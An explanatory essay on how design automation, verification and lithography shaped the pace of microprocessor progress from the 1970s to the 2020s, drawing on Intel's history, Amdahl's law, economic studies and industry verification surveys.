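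With a library in place, Intel could use TimberWolf, a Berkeley program that decides where the gates go. It works by simulated annealing, a method named after the slow cooling of metal:

1. The program starts from some arrangement of the gates and estimates the total length of wire it would need.
2. It moves one gate, or swaps two, and estimates the length again.
3. If the wire gets shorter, it keeps the change. If the wire gets longer by an amount *d*, it keeps the change anyway with probability e^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* is a number called the temperature.
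4. It repeats this a very large number of times while gradually lowering *T*.

The program accepts 61 percent of changes that add 10 units of wire when the temperature is 20, but less than 1 percent when it is 2. Accepting worse arrangements early on matters because a program that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck in an arrangement that no single move can improve, even though much better ones exist.

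Another program then lined up the gates in rows and drew the wires in the channels between them. Intel ran the software on an IBM 3081, a mainframe with spare computing time. On the 386, programs laid out most of the control logic, and people drew the data path (the circuits that hold and combine numbers), the connections at the edge of the chip and a few large arrays. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that many of their coworkers doubted the method until they saw the results.

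### Description languages and logic synthesis

People still had to decide which gates the chip needed. A program could do that only if it had a precise statement of what the circuit should compute, and Intel took about ten years to get one.

In the mid-1970s Intel wrote a simulator for logic gates and tried it on the 8086. It failed because the chip's unconventional circuits did not match the simulator's standard gates, and users had to read through masses of irrelevant timing warnings. In 1978, for an arithmetic chip called the 8087, engineers studied the finished drawings and wrote a FORTRAN program that behaved the same way as the chip. For the 80286, they wrote the program first. People then translated it by hand into drawings of gates and transistors, and a simulator compared the two versions signal by signal at each clock step. Anyone who changed one version had to change the other.

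Ordinary programming languages were too loose for automatic translation, so in 1985 and 1986 Intel engineers from Israel, Oregon and California developed a hardware description language, iHDL, which the company used until 2005.

For the 486 processor, Intel built a chain of programs that turned iHDL text into layout. The first programs compiled the text and separated the storage cells from the logic between them. MIS, an experimental tool by Berkeley students, then simplified the logic. For example, it could rewrite "(a and b) or (a and c)" as "a and (b or c)", which needs two gates instead of three. A further step matched the result to gates from the library. Other software then estimated delays and adjusted the gates' sizes, and the placement and routing programs drew the layout.

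With this chain, Intel's designers no longer had to draw circuit diagrams, choose gates or do layout by hand for the 486's control logic. They still built the data path by hand, because they could make it denser and faster that way. Gelsinger and colleagues believe the chain was the first of its kind in a major processor project, although several other companies ran similar projects in the 1980s.

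### Larger chips from similar projects

Intel's processors show whether all this shortened the work:

| Processor | Introduced | Years since the previous one | Transistors | Design method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 | 1971 | – | 2,300 | hand-drawn circuits, with layout tools taken over from memory chips |
| 8080 | 1974 | 3 | 6,000 | the same |
| 8086 | 1978 | 4 | 29,000 | gate simulation tried without success |
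| 80286 | 1982 | 4 | 134,000 | a working model first, translated by hand |
| 80386 | 1985 | 3 | 275,000 | programs lay out control logic |
| 486 | 1989 | 4 | 1,200,000 | programs also choose the gates for control logic |

A new processor appeared every three or four years throughout, with no sign that the intervals were shrinking, but the number of transistors grew about 520-fold, doubling every two years. Engineers worked on the 386 from 1982 to 1985 and on the 486 from 1986 to 1989. The 486 took about as long to design, although it had 4.4 times as many transistors and reused much less of the previous design.

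Intel expected the tools only to help it maintain its pace. Albert Yu, who managed the microprocessor division, argued that the company had to keep up a "two year beat" and could do so only with new tools and methods. The 486 team grew to about 100 people, and its managers doubted that they could find, train, pay and coordinate the much larger team that the old methods would have required.

Person-hours show a similar pattern, as far as anyone can reconstruct them. The five commercial chips in Patterson and Séquin's comparison averaged between 1,600 and 5,100 transistors per person-year of design and layout. A hundred people working for three years on the 486 would have produced 4,000 per person-year, or 8,000 if the team averaged half its final size. The number of transistors designed per person-year therefore may not have risen at all over the decade, or perhaps rose twofold, which is close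 to the eight-year doubling implied by Moore's 1979 figures.

Even this may overstate the gain. The 486 contained an 8-kilobyte cache, and if each bit took the usual six transistors, copies of one small cell made up about a third of the chip's transistors. But the 486 was also much more complicated than the chips of 1980, with overlapping instructions and a built-in unit for floating-point arithmetic, so each transistor may have taken more design work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) argues that it makes no sense to ask how many times faster hardware development has become over forty years unless the product, the staff and the standard of acceptance are comparable. The calculation is reliable only as evidence against a very large gain.

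Intel was also late to use its own processors to design new ones. The 386 team worked on IBM mainframes, which used chips other than Intel's processors. Late in the 486 project, Intel moved its designers to individual workstations. The designers were keen to use 386 machines to design the 486, and 486 machines to design the next processor, the Pentium.

### Amdahl's law for engineering work

Why did such large savings on single tasks do so little for whole projects? The usual answer is a formula that the computer designer Gene Amdahl's name has become attached to. Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If *p* is the share of the original time that can be made faster and *s* is how many times faster it becomes, the whole job speeds up by:

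speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The term 1 − *p* is the time that stays as it was, and *p*/*s* is what remains of the rest. The formula works as well for engineers' hours. Suppose, purely for illustration, that programs can take over 70 percent of the hours in a chip project. Tools that do this work 10 times faster speed up the project 2.7-fold, because 30 percent of the hours remain in full and the other 70 percent shrink to 7. Tools that are 100 times faster give 3.3-fold, and no tool can give more than that. The table shows the speed-up for other shares, which are equally illustrative:

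| Share of hours that tools can do | Tools 10 times faster | Tools 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Wang applies the same formula to programs that write hardware descriptions. If writing takes 20 percent of a project, a program that writes 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. Wang also points out that the formula assumes that tasks are done one after another. In real projects tasks overlap, so a faster tool may save no time if its output waits for a review, or more than expected if it lets two teams work in parallel.

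The formula does not fully explain the steady pace, because it sets a ceiling only for a fixed share *p*, and the share rose. At Intel, programs took over drawing polygons, then placing gates, then choosing them. If tools had taken over another tenth of the original hours every few years, the ceiling would have risen from 2 at 50 percent to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10 at 90 percent, a larger percentage gain each time. Steady automation of a fixed list of tasks should therefore have made projects speed up at an accelerating rate.

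The amount of design work grew as chips did. Suppose an old project took 100,000 hours, 70,000 of them on tasks that programs can do. If the next chip has four times as many transistors and every task grows in proportion, the old methods would need 400,000 hours. Tools that are 100 times faster cut the 280,000 automatable hours to 2,800, but the other tasks grow from 30,000 hours to 120,000. The new project therefore takes 122,800 hours, more than the old one. If the other tasks had only doubled, it would take 62,800.

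So whether projects become shorter depends mostly on how fast the remaining human work grows as chips grow. In the example, people's tasks now take up 98 percent of the hours, so making the same tools faster could save at most 2 percent. The next large gain has to come from automating work that people still do.

Much the same happened at Intel, where engineers built a new tool whenever a task became too painful. By the time of the Pentium, which followed the 486, the programs handled control logic well, and the data path had become the bottleneck because people still turned its circuit diagrams into layout. The layout designers had a better editor but kept drawing polygon by polygon out of habit. Some basic training and a few supporting programs tripled their output within weeks, so the obstacle was partly how they used the tools they already had.

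### The work that replaced drawing

People still had to decide what to build, and no program helped with that. Moore said in 1979 that, apart from memory, he had no idea how to take advantage of much larger chips. Factories could already make circuits two to three times as complex as Intel's processors of the time, but someone first had to think of a product that needed them. Designers faced the same problem with each new generation, and more transistors gave architects more possible uses to compare, such as a cache, wider data paths or a second arithmetic unit.

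Debugging also changed. On the 286, engineers found most of the slow signal paths only after the factory had delivered chips. They lowered the clock speed until the chip worked, raised it again, and then stretched individual clock pulses, such as the 49th in a test, to find which operation was failing. Other manufacturers licensed to make the 286 soon sold faster versions than Intel did. Intel responded with a program that adds up the delays along the paths through a circuit and reports the slowest. Engineers then had much less searching to do, but they still had to decide how to repair each path. On the 386, simulating the chip's logic became the largest use of the team's computers for the first time, and checking work continued to grow for decades.

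Intel needed engineers to work on the tools. For the 486, the head of microprocessor development gave the software department 15 of his own openings for engineers, and an Intel engineer spent two years with the Berkeley group. Agreeing on a single library of gates became one of the most political jobs in the company, because each project team wanted its own. Designers also resisted the restrictions that automation required, because they lost control over details they had been proud of.

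Designers then had to make the programs work together. The designers of CRISP, a Bell Labs processor with 172,163 transistors, had tools for everything from the instruction set to detailed timing. *Using CAD Tools in the Design of CRISP* (2007) lists practical problems with passing data from one tool to another and with limits on file size and total computing time. The team also mixed two ways of describing layout, which saved effort early in the project but caused trouble later.

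As a result, jobs became more specialised. In the early 1980s, Intel's ideal engineer could follow a design from the architecture down to the transistors. Clocked design then separated the engineers who worked on logic from those who worked on voltages and delays, and description languages turned the logic designers into programmers. Specialists have to agree on how their parts fit together, which is again work for people. Teams also kept growing, and by the time of the Pentium II, which had 7.5 million transistors, creating a chip like it involved hundreds of people, according to AFCEA, an American association for military electronics.

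### Memory chips as a comparison

Comparing memory chips with processors gives a rough idea of how much human design work slowed progress. Designers of memory chips draw one cell and repeat it, so each transistor takes very little effort to design. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on memory chips has doubled about every 18 months, against about two years for processors, and IEEE Spectrum attributes the difference mainly to the simpler design. Memory and logic chips relied on much the same progress in manufacturing, so the difference supports the view that design work held processors back.

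But the difference is modest, roughly hundredfold growth over ten years instead of 32-fold, and the memory chips' rate did not keep rising either. If human design work had been the only thing preventing acceleration, memory chips should have accelerated, since they needed so little of it. Better design tools could help processors use more of the transistors that factories could print, but how many the factories could print depended on how fast process technology advanced.

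## 1990s: the decade in which chip progress sped up

Process technology began to advance faster in the 1990s. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel listed the year in which a manufacturer first produced chips in volume with each new generation of lithography, the equipment that projects the circuit's pattern onto the wafer. The industry took an average of 3.0 years to shrink the smallest feature by 30 percent from 1969 to 1993, and 1.9 years from 1993 to 2005. Processor performance also grew nearly twice as fast in the 1990s as before. This was the one clear speed-up after Moore's revision of 1975, so if better computers ever made chip progress accelerate, the effect should be visible in this period.

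The date of the change is uncertain by a few years. The industry's planning documents first dated the change to 1995 and later to 1998, but Flamm thinks the mid-1990s is more likely.

### What a shorter interval does to cost

Flamm connects the timing of nodes to cost with an identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × silicon area per transistor

Good silicon is the area taken up by chips that work. In the ideal case, a new node halves the area per transistor. It also needs more expensive processing, but manufacturers offset much of this by moving to larger wafers every few years and by making fewer defective chips. Flamm therefore treats the cost of good silicon as roughly constant, which is slightly optimistic. The cost of processing a square centimetre, including defective chips, rose by 5.5 percent a year from 1983 to 1998, more than doubling over the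 period.

If the cost of good silicon is constant, the cost per transistor halves at each node. Halving every three years is a fall of 21 percent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3)), and halving every two years is a fall of almost 30 percent a year (1 − 0.5^(1/2)). After the switch to two years, the fall stays at that rate and would speed up again only if the interval shrank again. With a new node every year, for example, the cost would fall 50 percent a year.

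In *Moore's Law and the Economics of Leading Edge Semiconductors*, Flamm (2004) compared this arithmetic with data on actual chips. Memory chips did not fit it. The number of bits per unit area on the densest memory chips grew by 42 percent a year from 1976 to 1994, but by only 37 percent a year from 1996 to 1999. Flamm suspected that his data might have missed the most advanced manufacturers. The faster nodes are easier to see in Intel's Pentium processors, whose density grew by about 54 percent a year.

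### SEMATECH and the roadmap

In the early 1960s, chipmakers bought vacuum equipment and adapted it themselves. By about 2000, independent suppliers of chipmaking equipment were a $50 billion industry, according to workshop remarks by Bill Spencer of the research consortium International SEMATECH, published in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002). Dividing the work among firms made timing a problem, because a machine that prints finer lines is of little use until other firms have matching masks, light-sensitive materials and etching equipment. The slowest supplier therefore determines when a new node can start.

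Fourteen American chip manufacturers founded SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988 with government support (Flamm and Wang 2003, *SEMATECH Revisited*). These companies were losing market share to Japanese firms. From 1992 the consortium helped write a roadmap that set out which technical problems the industry had to solve for each coming node, and by when. The roadmap later became international. Flamm believes its sponsors wanted new nodes to arrive sooner and apparently succeeded for more than a decade.

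The dates fit this account. Spencer said that features had shrunk to 500 nm in 1992 and 350 nm in 1995, and that the roadmap expected 250 nm in 1998. The industry reached 250 nm in 1997 and 180 nm in 1999. Spencer asked why the industry had chosen two years between generations, but he had no real answer, except that a group of companies had apparently discussed it and decided that it was possible and therefore desirable.

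The roadmap did not schedule the speed-up, which is a problem for the account. According to Pillai, its 1990s editions kept forecasting a new node every three years, and only those of the early 2000s noted that nodes had been arriving every two years. The roadmap may still have helped as a target to beat, because a supplier that expects its rivals to be ready in 1998 has good reason to be ready in 1997. Flamm's 2004 slides describe Moore's law as having this effect on chip and equipment makers.

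Irwin and Klenow (1996) found that membership in the consortium led firms to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year in total, which suggests that the firms shared results instead of each paying for the same work. This is evidence that coordination saved money, but not that it made new nodes arrive sooner.

### Intel's recovery after leaving memory

Intel had a further reason to speed up, because its factories were well behind by the end of the 1980s. Memory chips had driven its manufacturing technology until 1985, when it left the memory business and concentrated its research on designing logic. According to Flamm's dates, Intel reached the 800 nm node in 1991, three years after the memory makers, but had caught up by the 250 nm node in 1997. Moving between those nodes took Intel six years and the memory makers nine, or about 1.8 and 2.8 years respectively for each 30 percent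 reduction in feature size.

By Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel's dates, Intel was only one year behind in 1991, so it would have had less catching up to do. On either set of dates, catching up cannot explain why Intel kept to a roughly two-year cycle long after 1997. By then it was at the frontier, and someone had to supply it with new equipment every two years.

### Pillai's model of equipment makers and chip firms

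Pillai tried to measure how much of the speed-up came from the equipment and how much from processor design. In his model, equipment makers improve their machines at random times, on average λ times a year. Each improvement shrinks the smallest printable transistor to a fixed fraction δ of its previous length.

In Pillai's model, the chip firm, represented by Intel, does not buy every improvement in equipment. Moving to a new vintage has a large fixed cost, because engineers have to perfect the manufacturing process again. Intel estimated this cost at $7 billion for its 32 nm node. The further the firm falls behind the best available equipment, the more it gains by moving, so its best policy is to wait until the lag reaches a threshold. Since all improvements are the same size, the firm buys after every *n*-th one. Intel did skip many vintages that the equipment makers sold.

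The firm then decides how many transistors to put on the chip. One percent more transistors raises performance by α percent, where α again stands for the quality of the design. But a larger chip is more likely to catch a speck of dust that ruins it. Pillai uses a standard formula in which the share of good chips is e^(−*A*), with *A* the chip's area in suitable units. The cost of a good chip is therefore proportional to e^*A*, and one percent more area raises it by *A* percent. The firm adds transistors until *A* equals α, whatever the size of a transistor, so it keeps the chip's area constant as transistors shrink.

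With constant area, performance grows as 1/ℓ^(1 + 2α), where ℓ is a transistor's length. Since ℓ shrinks at an average rate of λ × ln(1/δ) a year, the average growth rate of performance is:

growth rate = (1 + 2α) × λ × ln(1/δ)

The number *n* does not appear in the formula for the average growth rate, because a firm that buys equipment less often gets a larger improvement from each purchase. Pillai therefore rejects the internet boom as the cause of the speed-up. Strong demand could make Intel buy equipment more often, but each purchase would then bring a smaller improvement, and the average growth rate would stay the same. The argument assumes that λ is set outside the model. If the boom also paid for more research at the equipment makers, demand could have raised λ, and the model does not include that effect.

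### How Pillai divides the credit

Pillai estimated α from 453 Intel processors by measuring how steeply performance rose as transistors shrank. He obtained 0.53 for 1971–1989, 0.78 for 1990–2000 and 0.14 for 2001–2008. He estimated λ from only 13 intervals between Intel's moves to new equipment, which averaged 4.35 years in the early period and just over two years in both later ones. These intervals fit best if Intel bought every fourth improvement, which implies 0.92 improvements a year before 1990, 1.96 in the 1990s and 1.90 afterward.

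The growth rate of performance then changed by these factors from one period to the next:

| Change | Measured | Due to equipment makers | Due to Intel's designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 to 1990–2000 | 1.79 | 2.13 | 1.24 |
| 1990–2000 to 2001–2008 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Pillai concludes that the speed-up came almost entirely from faster innovation at the equipment makers, and that the later slowdown came from design. His factors for the slowdown multiply to roughly the overall change (0.97 × 0.50 is close to 0.46), but those for the speed-up multiply to 2.64 (2.13 × 1.24), far more than the overall change of 1.79. Pillai suggests that Intel adopted equipment late in the early years, so the true λ before 1990 was lower than his estimate. But a lower starting value would make the equipment makers' factor even larger.

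A simpler explanation is that Intel's early steps were bigger. Pillai treats the shrinkage per purchase as constant, although by his averages each purchase reduced transistor length to 0.6 of its previous value before 1990 and 0.7 afterward. Measuring shrinkage directly, instead of counting purchases, avoids this problem. Intel's transistors became ten times shorter in the 18 years from 1971 to 1989, and 7.7 times shorter in the 12 years from 1989 to 2001. The yearly rate of shrinkage therefore rose by about a third rather than doubling. Multiplying this factor of 1.33 by 1.24 for design gives 1.65, much closer to the measured 1.79.

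This calculation gives design perhaps two fifths of the credit, a good deal more than Pillai does. That share is uncertain because the early estimate of α is so imprecise (standard error 0.18) that α may not have changed at all between the two periods. His main point still holds, since the lithography dates also show equipment improving faster.

His label for the later slowdown could also mislead, because Intel's designers had not become less skilful. The model assumes that shorter transistors always make a chip proportionally faster, so anything that prevents this lowers the estimate of α. Pillai himself attributes the drop to heat, which forced Intel to abandon its old approach to design.

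### Falling prices, competition and markups

Economists noticed the speed-up mainly through prices. In *Information Technology and the U.S. Economy*, Jorgenson (2001) linked the sudden fall in chip prices in 1994 and 1995 to the change from a three-year to a two-year cycle, which he attributed to stronger competition among chipmakers. He did not test this explanation. He wrote that no existing model of the chip market explained the shorter cycle, and warned that the faster price decline might be temporary.

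Competition can lower prices in two ways. It can push firms to adopt new technology sooner, or it can simply reduce the markup, the ratio of price to average cost. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel separated the markup from the cost per transistor, using the accounts of Intel for processors and of Micron, an American manufacturer, for memory. The table shows yearly price changes in percent, and below them the contribution of each factor in percentage points:

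| | Processors, 1988–1994 | Processors, 1994–2001 | Memory, 1990–1995 | Memory, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted price | −30.0 | −63.1 | −14.9 | −53.6 |
| Markup | +2.8 | −5.3 | +14.5 | −14.7 |
| Cost per transistor | −32.1 | −34.7 | −24.6 | −45.0 |
| Interaction of the two | −0.9 | +1.8 | −3.6 | +6.6 |
| Other quality and errors | +0.2 | −25.0 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

The yearly fall in processor prices sped up by 33 percentage points, but less than 3 points came from a faster decline in cost per transistor. Changes in markups contributed about 8. Most of the rest is a residual that includes measurement errors and improvements not reflected in transistor counts, such as better architecture. For memory chips, costs did fall much faster, but the change in markups was even larger, because Micron's profits rose before 1995 and fell afterward.

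In *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* (2002), Aizcorbe also found that Intel's markups on processors shrank substantially. Flamm's 2004 slides are less clear on this. In the American chip industry as a whole, profit margins before fixed costs rose from about 40 percent in the late 1980s to 65 percent in the late 1990s, though the rise may only reflect a shift toward more profitable products and manufacturing abroad.

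So prices greatly exaggerate how much the technology sped up. Competition explains part of the fall in prices fairly well, but the evidence that it shortened the cycle is weak. Intel's main rival, AMD, caught up during the 1990s and fell back afterward, which fits Jorgenson's view. However, Pillai cites a study of the two companies that found competition from AMD made Intel innovate less.

### Whether cheaper computers shortened the cycle

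Equipment makers could have become faster because their engineers had better computers. This is part of the loop Flamm describes, and it is consistent with Pillai's model, which takes λ as given. Pillai leaves the reason for λ's rise to further research.

The timing counts against computers as the main cause of the speed-up. Processor performance grew by about 50 percent a year in the 1990s, or 58-fold in ten years. If this alone cut the interval between nodes from three years to two, then the roughly 90-fold rise from 1971 to 1989 should have shortened the interval by at least as large a proportion. But based on the lithography dates, the interval averaged about 3.0 years in both 1969–1979 and 1979–1990. Performance rose another fivefold from 2001 to 2008, which by the same rule should have cut the interval from 2 years to 1.7, but Intel's interval stayed at about 2.1.

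This test is rough because it uses the speed of Intel's processors as a stand-in for the computing that equipment engineers had. It also leaves two possibilities open. Simulation may have become useful rather suddenly, once it was accurate enough to replace some experiments, which could have caused a one-time speedup. Or computers may have helped all along while each node was harder to develop than the last, so the interval between nodes would have grown without them.

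Spencer's description of lithography suggests that trial and error still mattered a lot. The width of the finest printable line depends on the wavelength of the light, the lens and a constant that engineers find by experiment. He said that engineers had improved this constant by a factor of two since 1995, although nobody knew what determined it. He did not say how much simulation had contributed.

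The share of the speed-up that came from computers is unknown, but better records could help settle it. Pillai could not find a complete list of the equipment makers' improvements, or the dates when many of them became available. It would also help to know how many engineers these firms employed, how much computing they used, and how long each stage of development took before and after the change.

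The causes with the most support would all be expected to work only once, and none made the next shortening of the cycle easier. Once Intel had caught up with the memory makers, it could not speed up further by catching up. A roadmap can remove the months in which finished equipment waits for a missing material, but the cycle still can't be shorter than the time the slowest supplier needs. The gains from better manufacturing were also running out. Spencer reported that more than 90 percent of chips already worked within six to nine months of a factory's opening, so reducing defects could not lower costs much further.

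The shorter cycle also meant more work for designers, because the number of transistors they had to use and check now doubled every two years instead of every three.

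## 1990s to 2010s: simulating and checking each chip on the previous generation's computers

During the 1990s, checking a new processor before manufacture grew to require thousands of computers. Engineers ran a model of the new chip on machines built from older, smaller chips, so this work may have used up much of the computing power that each generation added. A former Intel engineer later made a similar argument from his own experience. If each generation of computers always takes the same time to check the next generation's chip, chips improve exponentially, but their growth rate does not increase.

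Chipmakers check so much before manufacturing because errors are slow to correct afterward. A corrected version of a chip, called a respin, usually needs new masks and then months in the factory.

### Simulation, emulation and proof

A logic simulator keeps a list of the values in the chip's storage cells. For every clock cycle, it works out what the gates do with these values and updates the list. The gates on a real chip all work at once, but an ordinary computer has to go through them mostly one after another, so simulating a large processor is extremely slow. Intel's model of the complete Pentium 4 ran at 3 to 5 cycles per second on computers with Pentium III processors, while the finished chip ran at 1.4 billion cycles per second. At that speed, one computer needs between 9 and 15 years to simulate one second of the chip's work. Wang also points out that passing a simulation is evidence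 only about the runs that engineers tried.

Hardware emulation is much faster than software simulation. Engineers load the design into a machine full of reprogrammable chips, whose gates they can connect in any pattern, so the gates work at the same time, as they do in a finished chip. Intel emulated the original Pentium at 300,000 cycles per second, according to its slides for the Hot Chips conference. The finished chip, at 60 or 66 MHz, was only about 200 times faster. Intel's engineers could start all the major operating systems on the emulator and run dozens of applications. They found several errors this way and estimated that emulation saved a few months in 1993.

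Emulation takes a lot of preparation, because engineers have to divide the logic among many chips and put the memories on separate boards. It doesn't reproduce the exact delays and voltages of the real silicon, and it tests the design only on the programs that engineers run.

Formal verification can cover every case. Engineers state a property, such as that an adder's output always equals the sum of its inputs, and a program tries to prove it or find a counterexample. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3 × 10^38 possible combinations, far too many to simulate, but a proof can cover them all.

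Programs for proving a circuit correct run out of time or memory long before they can handle a whole processor, because each extra storage cell doubles the number of states the circuit could be in. Some tools check only a limited number of cycles from a starting state, so they miss any error that takes longer to appear. Even a circuit proven to meet its specification can be faulty, because the specification itself may be wrong.

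### The Pentium division error

Intel ran trillions of cycles on its Pentium emulator and still sold the chip with an error in its division circuit. The Pentium divides much as people do on paper. It guesses a digit of the answer, multiplies the guess by the divisor, subtracts the result from the remainder, and repeats. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, a December 1994 Microprocessor Report article, describes how the chip uses seven bits of the remainder and four bits of the divisor to look up each guess, between −2 and 2, in a table with 2,048 possible entries. Because guesses can be negative, the next step can correct one that was slightly off.

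The table was missing five entries that the chip needed. When a division reached one of them, the chip used a wrong guess, and the final answer could be off by up to one part in 16,000. Intel blamed an error in the script that produced the table. In *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Ken Shirriff examined the circuit on the chip and found 16 missing entries, only five of which cause errors. He attributes the missing entries to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition.

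More computing power would not necessarily have exposed such a mistake. Someone who believes that a calculation can never reach a table entry has no reason to test that entry, and random tests rarely hit it. Intel at first treated the problem as minor, but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

Checking still missed some errors. Within days of launching its next processor, the Pentium Pro, Intel published a list of 30 known problems, as Linley Gwennap reported in Microprocessor Report. Intel had already fixed ten of them in the version it was then making.

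### Validating the Pentium 4

Intel had a strong incentive to check more thoroughly from then on. Bob Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* describes how it checked the Pentium 4, which took over a million lines of hardware description code. Intel began with ten people from the Pentium Pro project and hired about 60 more in 1997 and 1998, mostly new graduates. At one point the original team spent a quarter of its time on recruiting.

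The computing pool grew to several thousand machines, which the team kept busy more than 90 percent of the time. The machines also improved during the project. The oldest IBM workstations ran the full model at about half a cycle per second, and the Pentium III machines that replaced them were six to ten times faster. By tape-out, in December 1999, the pool was simulating 5 to 6 billion cycles a week and had completed 238 billion in total. The finished Pentium 4 could run through that many cycles in less than three minutes. (Bentley compares the total to two minutes on a 1 GHz processor, but it comes to almost four.)

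Intel recorded 7,855 logic errors before tape-out. Simulation found 5,809 of them, and people found another 1,554 by reading the code. Formal verification and several smaller methods found the remaining 492.

Formal verification found only a little over 100 errors, and to find them engineers had to maintain more than 10,000 proofs as the design changed. But Bentley believed that about 20 of these errors would have escaped every other check before manufacture. One of them made multiplication go wrong for about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of numbers. A computer testing a billion pairs per second would take about 16,000 years, on average, to find it, so a better method helps far more with such an error than a faster computer does.

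Slow simulation also affected what people tested. Intel's engineers had written over 12,000 test programs to explore the processor's instructions, but found that these programs reached less than 10 percent of the microcode (the chip's built-in routines for complicated instructions). The engineers had set up memory to avoid slow operations because the simulation ran at only 3 cycles per second. After they changed the tests, they found several more errors.

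### How fast the work grows

Simulation work is roughly the number of gates times the number of clock cycles simulated. Suppose that a new generation doubles the gates, and that engineers also have to simulate twice as many cycles. The work then rises fourfold. If computers have only doubled in power, the same number of machines needs twice as long, and an unchanged schedule needs twice as many machines. The table varies the assumption about cycles while gates and computing power per machine both double:

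| Cycles simulated in each new generation | Work | Machines for an unchanged schedule | Machines after five generations | Feedback strength with a fixed number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |
| 41% more | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 5.7 times | 0.5 |
| 2 times | 4 times | 2 times | 32 times | 0 |
| 4 times | 8 times | 4 times | 1,024 times | −1 |

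The last column gives the feedback strength for an imaginary industry in which only simulation takes time. If cycles double, each generation takes twice as long as the last. Growth would accelerate only if engineers checked a larger chip with fewer cycles.

These results depend on computers improving only as fast as chips grow. In the 1990s, processor performance slightly more than doubled every two years, so simulation could have become a little faster each generation, but only if the number of cycles had stayed nearly constant.

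The number of simulated cycles needed to check a chip almost certainly rose from the Pentium Pro to the Pentium 4. Bentley gives no cycle count for the Pentium Pro, so the evidence is indirect. Intel's engineers recorded 350 percent more errors before tape-out on the Pentium 4 than on the Pentium Pro, and each correction can require new runs. The Pentium 4 also had new features that needed their own tests. For example, it saved power by switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip under about 350 conditions. Engineers ran the same set of tests with this feature on and off and compared the results cycle by cycle, which doubled the cycles for that set.

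It is less clear whether cycles rose as fast as gates, and engineers found ways to avoid simulating every gate. Intel divided the Pentium 4 into six clusters and tested each separately, which was much faster than running the full model. More than half of the errors found by simulation were found in these smaller models. The growth in work therefore probably lies between the second and third rows of the table, although the records are too thin to rule out faster growth.

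The number of cycles to simulate is also partly the manufacturer's choice, because testing has no natural end point. The Pentium 4 team tracked over 250,000 situations involving more than one unit of the chip, and its tests had reached only about 75 percent of them by tape-out. A company can run more tests if it has more computers, or accept more risk if it has fewer. Some of the computing power used for testing therefore made chips more reliable, an improvement that does not appear in a chart of speed or transistor counts.

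### Buying more machines

If simulation was holding projects back, why didn't chipmakers buy more computers? They could afford them. For illustration, 3,000 machines at $3,000 each would cost $9 million, about 2 percent of what the division error cost Intel. Thousands of independent tests can also run at once on separate machines.

Intel bought more machines, and this apparently worked. According to Bentley, the team kept validation "off the critical path to tapeout", meaning that other work determined the date. The chip borrowed almost nothing from earlier designs, yet Intel needed only ten months from tape-out to approval for mass production, a company record for a new design. Bentley had an interest in presenting his team's work as a success, but his account is still evidence that computing time did not directly set the length of projects.

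Adding machines doesn't make a single test run faster, though, because each test has to run its cycles in order. At 4 cycles per second, a test of a million cycles takes about three days, and a test of a billion takes about eight years. Engineers needed emulators or faster processors for long tests.

People also had to write the tests, work out why they failed, and correct the design. Intel traced the Pentium 4's errors to their causes and found that the largest category was slips such as typing mistakes and careless copying (12.7 percent), followed by misunderstandings between people (11.4 percent). Simulation can expose such errors, but someone still has to decide what the design should have done. This human work stayed slow as computers got faster, so it limited how much they could speed up the whole design process, as Amdahl's law describes.

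So absorption explains rising costs better than it explains long projects. If the number of simulated cycles doubles with every generation, a company has to double its number of machines each time to keep to its schedule, which adds to the growing cost of research. Faster computers still helped, because without them the company would have needed four times as many machines.

### What the industry surveys show

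The Wilson Research Group surveys provide the longest record of how well chip projects go. They continue a series that Ron Collett International began with surveys in 2002 and 2004. Mentor Graphics, a maker of design software that later became part of Siemens, commissioned another firm to revive the survey in 2007 and hired Wilson from 2010 (Siemens, 2013). One of the main questions is whether the first manufactured version of a chip was good enough for production or needed a respin, meaning the design had to be revised and manufactured again.

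| Survey | Right at first silicon | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of earlier years | about 30% | about two thirds |
| 2020 | 32% | – |
| 2022 | 24% | – |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, gives the typical values in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Flaherty gives the figures for 2020 to 2024 in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. The 5 percent comes from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

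The long stable period fits the absorption explanation well. Chips grew enormously and verification tools and methods improved, but the share of projects that succeeded at the first attempt stayed within a fairly narrow range. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* draws much the same conclusion, that the industry appeared to be absorbing rising complexity. The stable rate could also have a simpler cause. If managers usually stop testing once another month of checks costs more than the risk of a respin, the success rate can stay stable for decades even though the tools change.

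The later collapse is harder to interpret. Siemens, which sponsors the surveys, sells verification software, so it benefits when customers believe that verification is in trouble. Flaherty quotes a Siemens manager calling the fall "astonishing and shocking" in an article that also presents the company's new verification tools. The surveys are blind, which reduces Siemens's influence on the answers but not on how the company presents them.

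The sample also changed. Until 2022 Wilson recruited participants from industry lists, including members of Siemens' Verification Academy, but in 2024 it switched to a company that supplies screened respondents. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, results from before and after the switch are not directly comparable. The fall from 24 to 14 percent coincided with the switch. The fall from 14 to 5 percent came afterward and is too large to be random noise, given the 320 chip projects in the 2026 sample. But that sample had an especially large share of projects on processors and AI accelerators, which are difficult chips.

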